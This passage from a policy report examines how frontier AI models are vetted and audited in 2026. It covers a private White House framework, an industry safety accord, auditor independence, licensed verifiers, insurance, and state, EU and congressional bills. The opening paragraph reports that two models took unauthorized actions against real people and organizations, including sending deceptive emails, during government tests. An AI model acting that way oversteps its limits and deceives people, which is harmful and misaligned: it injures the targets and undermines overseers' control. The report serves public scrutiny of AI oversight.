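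Money can't be the whole explanation, because the government's AI Security Institute, which sells nothing, also overestimated its control during tests in July. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, such as sending deceptive emails, and that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards, but it said it still didn't fully understand why they had turned to real targets.

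### The framework that the White House kept private

Mythos also changed how the government judges AI models. President Trump had taken office promising to free AI from regulation, but in May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to vet the most powerful models and that Mythos' ability to find security flaws had hastened the shift. An executive order on June 2 gave officials 60 days to write a voluntary framework. Developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before wider release, and officials would measure its hacking ability with a classified benchmark.

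Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) confirmed that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft before the deadline. Politico reported that they did so jointly, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The companies asked that developers remain free to run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a model, without government interference, and the White House agreed. A legal blog, Data Privacy and Security Insider, says the three companies "jointly submitted edits," but it was relaying someone else's report. It is therefore well established that the companies commented and that officials accepted at least one request, but less certain whether the companies wrote any of the text.

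On August 4, officials briefed a group of companies that also included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that the officials told the companies the framework would not be published. Earlier that day, Semafor had written that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had not yet seen the framework's details. This is consistent with the Axios account if three of those companies had seen a draft but not the final version.

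Outsiders know the framework's contents mostly from Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models. While the government reviews a model, the developer has to limit its employees' access to it and log who uses it.

These terms seem to fall short of what Anthropic wanted. Amodei had wanted mandatory tests for open and closed models, but got voluntary tests for closed models only. Restricting employees' access could also slow a developer's own research. But smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval, and a company left out of the discussions can't easily decide whether to take part in a process it hasn't read about. The arrangement also resembles what contracting lawyers call biased ground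 rules, because companies helped shape a test they would then take.

Officials have good reasons to consult developers, as HHS did when it asked vaccine makers what they could deliver. They also have good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, since developers could train their models to do well on it and criminals could learn from it. Neither reason justifies keeping the definition of a covered model or the agencies' roles secret. On August 3, five Democratic senators asked for a public framework, with a classified annex if necessary, and asked whether independent experts would take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The voluntary accord that leading companies signed in September relies partly on outside auditors, who also need a standard to check against.

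### Weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps online messages and payments secret. They had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had told the US government before the announcement. They did not name the affected algorithms or explain how the models had found the weaknesses, so outsiders were even less able to check this warning. They said that the public faced no immediate threat, that newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected, and that both companies would move to those standards in the first half of 2027.

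Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it involved algorithms now in use, according to the news site The Record. The agency saw no immediate threat. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance. Three days before the companies' statement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive government networks to speed up their own move to the new standards.

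The agency's confirmation makes it very unlikely that the companies invented the problem. Outsiders can't learn from it how serious the weaknesses are, how much computing power an attack would need or how soon other people might find them. A bank would want these facts before deciding how quickly to replace its systems. Selling replacement cryptography isn't either company's main business, so their gain is less direct than a vaccine maker's. But the announcement advertised the power of models that customers couldn't yet buy.

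Secrecy is easier to justify here than for the White House framework, because publishing the methods could help criminals before anyone had repaired the systems. Anthropic has already used a partial remedy. For flaws that Mythos Preview had found but nobody had yet fixed, it published a cryptographic hash of the details, which is a short code computed from a document that changes if the document does. When Anthropic later releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had the same text on the earlier date. This prevents a company from improving its claim afterward, though it doesn't show that the claim is true or important. Governments could also have mathematicians who don't work for either company repeat the analysis in private, because everyone who checks a mathematical weakness correctly will get the same answer, which isn't true of estimates of the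 yearly chance of an anthrax attack.

### When a true warning helps the company that gives it

Outsiders have largely confirmed what developers said about their models' abilities. Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting flaws than its predecessors, and several companies' models have broken into real systems. The developers' predictions about harm are mostly untested. Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available, so no one knows how much damage a general release would have done. Epoch AI thought that companies would have had to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks, which is plausible but still a forecast. The 2023 warning about extinction is even further from being tested. Evidence about hacking should at least come sooner than evidence about anthrax, because criminals attack computers every day.

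A confirmed warning can still help the company that issued it sell its product. A company that says its model can find flaws that experts missed for 27 years is describing both a danger and a product, so stronger evidence of the danger also makes better advertising. Anthropic could offer software companies a list of flaws in their own code, whereas a vaccine buyer has to take the seller's word that the disease will come.

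An accurate warning can also give a company influence over the remedy, as in Stigler's example of oil import limits. With Mythos, Anthropic decided which companies could start repairing their software first, and developers of important software who were not on the list had to wait. Someone had to choose quickly, and no public body was ready. Anthropic wrote in April that an independent organization might be the best home for such work in the medium term. Six months later, Anthropic was still deciding who qualified when it expanded the program that gives security teams access to its most capable models.

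## Rules for outside AI auditors, 2025 and 2026

Until late 2026, most frontier developers could decide whether to let outsiders check their safety work. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) promised to accept outside checks when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.

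Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers of protection in the two-page accord. A company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" should check them again. A committee of independent directors should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

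Nobody can enforce the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing." Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for anyone to come in and examine such complex models, even though the plan relies on outside auditors. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start, and its text allows for later laws.

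The White House published the accord's first deadlines on December 3, after a meeting with the companies, but set none for finishing an audit. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

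A company must hire its auditor a month before its standards are due, so the two may sign a contract without knowing what the auditor will measure the company against. The auditor could help write the standards, but then it would be judging its own work. A company could also make its audit easier by setting low internal standards, although the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to work out common ones.

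### What "independent" leaves open

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that audits technology companies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the serious risks. Customers might still read the favorable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, use defined criteria and submit to outside review.

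In its commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), A-LIGN, another audit firm, asks for rules that would protect careful auditors from careless ones who charge less. The underpaid pollution auditors in Gujarat showed that the danger is real.

Both firms would profit from the rules they want. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as Desai's article discloses, and a rule requiring accreditation would shut out competitors without it. Some of the people who know most about testing frontier models work at small research groups that have never done a conventional audit. Desai grants that technical evaluators and professional auditors each lack some of the other's skills, and recommends accreditation only "where appropriate." The gap in the accord is real regardless of who points it out. The four layers, as Infosecurity Magazine describes them, also don't specify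 who pays the auditor or whether the public will see the results.

### Conditions drafted by evaluators

Evaluators had proposed stricter terms eleven days before the accord. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter about evaluators who work inside a developer, signed by more than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Under its terms, the developer should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds. The evaluator should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, be able to speak directly to the board, and publish its findings and evidence. The developer could seek redactions for a limited time to protect, for example, trade secrets, privacy or public safety.

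The rule about other business would probably exclude Accenture, a large user of Anthropic's programming tool, although the firm seems to meet Anthropic's own, looser test of independence. Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into in July. Hugging Face distributes open-weight models that compete with Claude, so it might benefit from a harsh assessment, whereas Accenture would benefit from a mild one. Hiring both would not make either neutral, but readers could learn from comparing their findings. Under the letter's proposals, developers would use several evaluators and let them say where they disagree.

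SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, has published its own version of these rules, based on a standard it helped the Forum write. It asks companies to cover its costs for some work and takes no money for other work, and it discloses which in its public reports. Developers may identify confidential business information before publication but may not remove an unfavorable result. SecureBio keeps a holdout set of questions, as Epoch AI does with FrontierMath, but it also withholds the answers to its other private tests from developers.

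Under these conditions, the developer still chooses the evaluator and may pay it. Even if the fee doesn't depend on what the evaluator finds, the developer can decline to hire that evaluator again. The letter calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, but doesn't say where the money would come from.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that rotating evaluators can keep them from growing too familiar with the developer, and warns against giving the developer too much control over evaluators' notes and records. Rotation will be hard while so few groups can do the work. A new team also needs time to learn a developer's systems, and may miss things the old team would have caught.

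### An auditor of auditors

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and dozens of coauthors published *Frontier AI Auditing*, which borrows more from financial auditing. The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, the best that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more private information and examine the company as a whole, including models that only its staff use. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do an audit at either of the top two levels.

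The proposal would have developers and auditors disclose their financial relationships, and employees would have to wait before moving between the two. Standard contracts would stop a developer from shopping for a lenient auditor. Shopping can get an unsafe model passed even if every auditor is honest. If each auditor has a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and their errors are independent, a developer that can try five auditors and publish only the best result has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass.

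A nonprofit body would also oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much like the board that Congress created after Enron. Some evidence supports this kind of oversight, since foreign auditors whom that board could inspect gave more warnings than those it could not. Auditors would send their full reports to the company's executives and board, and sometimes to regulators, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Findings would lapse when the facts behind them changed, which could happen within days or weeks.

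Payment is again the weak point. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but do not require any such measure before the proposal goes ahead. Bond ratings rose when the rated companies began paying for them, and inspectors may not notice a bias that small and widely shared. The proposal's contributors also include people from METR and Apollo Research, which would have more work if developers adopted it.

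### Licensed verifiers

Several bills rely on independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government licenses to check developers against the safety outcomes it wants. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea partly to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Legislators understand frontier models less well than developers do, and detailed rules may soon be out of date. Private verifiers could update their methods faster, and competition would reward better methods.

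Competition among verifiers could also reward leniency. The institute notes that under the main proposals, developers would usually select and pay their own verifiers. A license sets a minimum standard, but developers can still choose the most lenient verifier who meets it. Gujarat's regulator also certified its auditors, but false reports were still common.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes fixes for the independent verification model. A separate fund would pay the verifiers, and a public or standalone body would license them. Each verifier would write down its questions and methods before testing, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over access. If a company withheld information, the verifier could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, instead of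 passing the company. The company and the licensing body would see the full report, and the public would get a statement of what the verifier had tested, the overall result and its limits.

Kalkar and colleagues would also send disputed findings to a second panel that had no part in the original work and was paid from a reserve in the fund. But the company is the party most likely to dispute a finding, and it has no reason to dispute one that is too favorable. The panel would therefore mostly correct findings that were too harsh, unless the fund's administrator also had it redo some favorable assessments.

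A license can't do much about shared beliefs either. Kalkar and colleagues quote researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, who see "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff. People who know one another and think alike may overlook the same dangers. Kalkar and Chowdhury work for Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems, and they want verifiers to cover everyday harms as well as catastrophes. That would enlarge the market for firms like theirs, but it is also a reasonable response to the narrowness they describe.

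### A common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that individual developers no longer choose or pay their own assessors. Each large AI company would instead contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would rotate and have a protected way to report interference, and a second person would review each assessor's work (the "four-eyes principle").

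Anthropic says it would prefer this kind of pooled fund, but the sums look small beside those in its arrangement with Accenture. The two companies each expect to invest an average of at least $200 million a year, four times the largest contribution that Koivula and Tlaie had in mind.

A fund that chooses assessors can't make developers give them access. A company that disliked the results could also stop contributing, and with so few large developers, losing one would greatly reduce the budget. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, start the fund and provide its first money, which would give the companies influence when the rules are written. They propose the independent administrator partly to ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money. A law could solve the problems of access and withdrawal by making assessments and contributions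 compulsory.

### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law and AI would rather make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer would assess a developer's risks before setting the premium. The developer could still shop around, but an insurer that won customers by ignoring danger would eventually pay for the harm.

This works best for harms that happen often enough to produce claims. For a rare catastrophe, it may take a long time. An insurer that sets its premium for a 0.1% yearly chance of disaster when the real chance is 1% will still probably go twenty years without a claim. During that time, it will look better run than a careful competitor that charges ten times as much.

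The insurer's loss also stops at the policy's limit. If a policy pays up to $1 billion and a disaster costs $100 billion, the insurer would cover only 1% of the damage. Koivula and Tlaie, who see a role for insurance in the long run, concede that the global nature of AI risks makes them difficult to insure. *Frontier AI Auditing* urges governments to settle insurers' requests about excluding AI risks from their policies, which suggests that some insurers would rather not cover these risks. If a government backed the insurers, as the US government did for terrorism, more of them would take part, but with less of their own money at stake.

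### What states have enacted

Illinois has gone further than any other state that Kalkar and colleagues list. Its SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an outside audit of their catastrophic risk assessments every year from 2028. Auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of frontier companies. The rule's effect depends largely on how officials and courts read that phrase, because an auditor paid by the developer is not financially independent in the ordinary sense. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, the institute Brundage founded, endorsed the bill.

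The Institute for Law and AI says that California's SB 813 failed, and describes a version that would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met a private body's standards. But the later survey by Kalkar and colleagues lists the bill as enacted in September 2026, in a form that lets a state agency approve verifiers but does not require developers to hire one. Both could be right about different versions of the bill. Kalkar and colleagues also list a companion law, AB 1405, that requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

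Connecticut has created a pilot program with up to five approved verifiers. A company can use a verifier's certificate as evidence in a civil case, which gives it another reason to look for a lenient verifier. Virginia has ordered a study of such a program, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary license for verifiers that the state could revoke if they lost their independence.

Laws that require companies to hire an auditor may still achieve little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The center warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

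Supporters of licensed verifiers also cite public opinion. In a 2025 survey by Fathom, a nonprofit that drafts model laws for such verifiers, 70% of Americans called them an important first step. Fathom was measuring support for its own proposal, so the result calls for some of the same caution as a vaccine maker's survey about biological attacks.

### Europe's unfinished definition

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out how developers can comply, including when they need outside evaluators. The code calls for developers to give those evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, planned for July 15, on how independent and qualified such evaluators should be. As with the White House accord, companies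 were expected to use outside evaluators before there was a definition of who counts as one.

The Commission can also evaluate models itself and appoint independent experts to help. Draft rules would give evaluators access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the computers that run it and anything the developer's employees can reach, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI regulation. The institute welcomed the draft because outsiders who can only question a model may miss serious risks, and because clear powers would avoid long court battles over access. Evaluators with a legal right to access have less need to stay on good terms with the developer.

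### The bills in Congress

As of December 4, 2026, none of the three main proposals in Congress for regulating frontier AI had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Under one of them, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, verifiers licensed through the Commerce Department would assess the largest developers every six months and report to federal officials. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so verifiers would have more freedom to decide what is good enough. An earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have protected verifiers from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. That protection might attract more firms, but a verifier that was careless but not willfully at fault would have risked little beyond losing its license.

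Anthropic circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. Evaluators would not need a license under this draft, The Next Web reported that month. One argument for this is that the field is small, and a slow or politically motivated licensing office could keep out the few groups that know how to do the work. But without licensing, developers have an even freer choice of evaluator, and no official can disqualify a bad one.

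Under the draft, whatever evaluators found, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues describe the threshold as a biological weapon, cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. METR's October review of Anthropic would not have met that test, because it raised doubts about the company's safeguards but did not prove imminent disaster. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the draft's wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

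The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers would not choose or pay the evaluators and could not exclude them. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and the evaluators would still have superiors who could influence their work.

### When the evaluator works for the government

The main US testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, belongs to the Commerce Department and is supposed to operate independently. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

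The report does not show that anyone changed a test result. Presidents supervise executive agencies, and an adviser could have good reasons to want early news of a dangerous model. But a finding that the companies' safeguards had failed would embarrass this White House, which negotiated the accord and praised the companies for policing themselves. An informal arrangement also leaves fewer records than a formal one, which makes it harder for Congress or the public to learn whether someone asked for a softer conclusion.

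Several proposals would give the center power over private evaluators, so its independence affects more than its own tests. The Great American AI Act draft would have had the center license these evaluators, and the FRONTIER Act would have it develop the methods they use. Political pressure on the center could then affect every licensed verifier.

### The designs compared

None of these designs combines the Gujarat experiment's random assignment, payment from a central pool and random re-checks. The common fund has the central pool and could easily add the other two. Re-checks would be harder to arrange than they were for chimneys, though, because a developer may have changed the model before a second team arrives. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Developers could make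 re-checks easier by keeping an exact copy of each version an auditor has tested.

| Design | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who re-checks the work | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | Not settled | No outside body; a board committee oversees | The board committee |
| Conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum | The developer, within limits on ownership and other business | The developer or others, but never depending on the findings | Other evaluators may disagree openly | The public, after limited redactions |
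| *Frontier AI Auditing* | The developer, under standard contracts | Usually the developer, until someone finds a better model | A nonprofit auditor of auditors | Executives and the board in full, sometimes regulators; the public in summary |
| Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The licensing agency can oversee verifiers | Federal officials |
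| Licensed verifiers as Kalkar and colleagues would design them | A fund's administrator | The fund | A separate panel, mainly for disputed findings | The company and licensing body in full; the public in summary |
| Common fund proposed by Koivula and Tlaie | The fund | AI companies together, with some donations | A second reviewer | Not settled |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, which the developer chooses | The developer, through its premium | No routine re-check, but the insurer pays for some of its errors | The insurer; the public only if a law requires it |
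| Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act | The government | The government | Not settled | Not settled |
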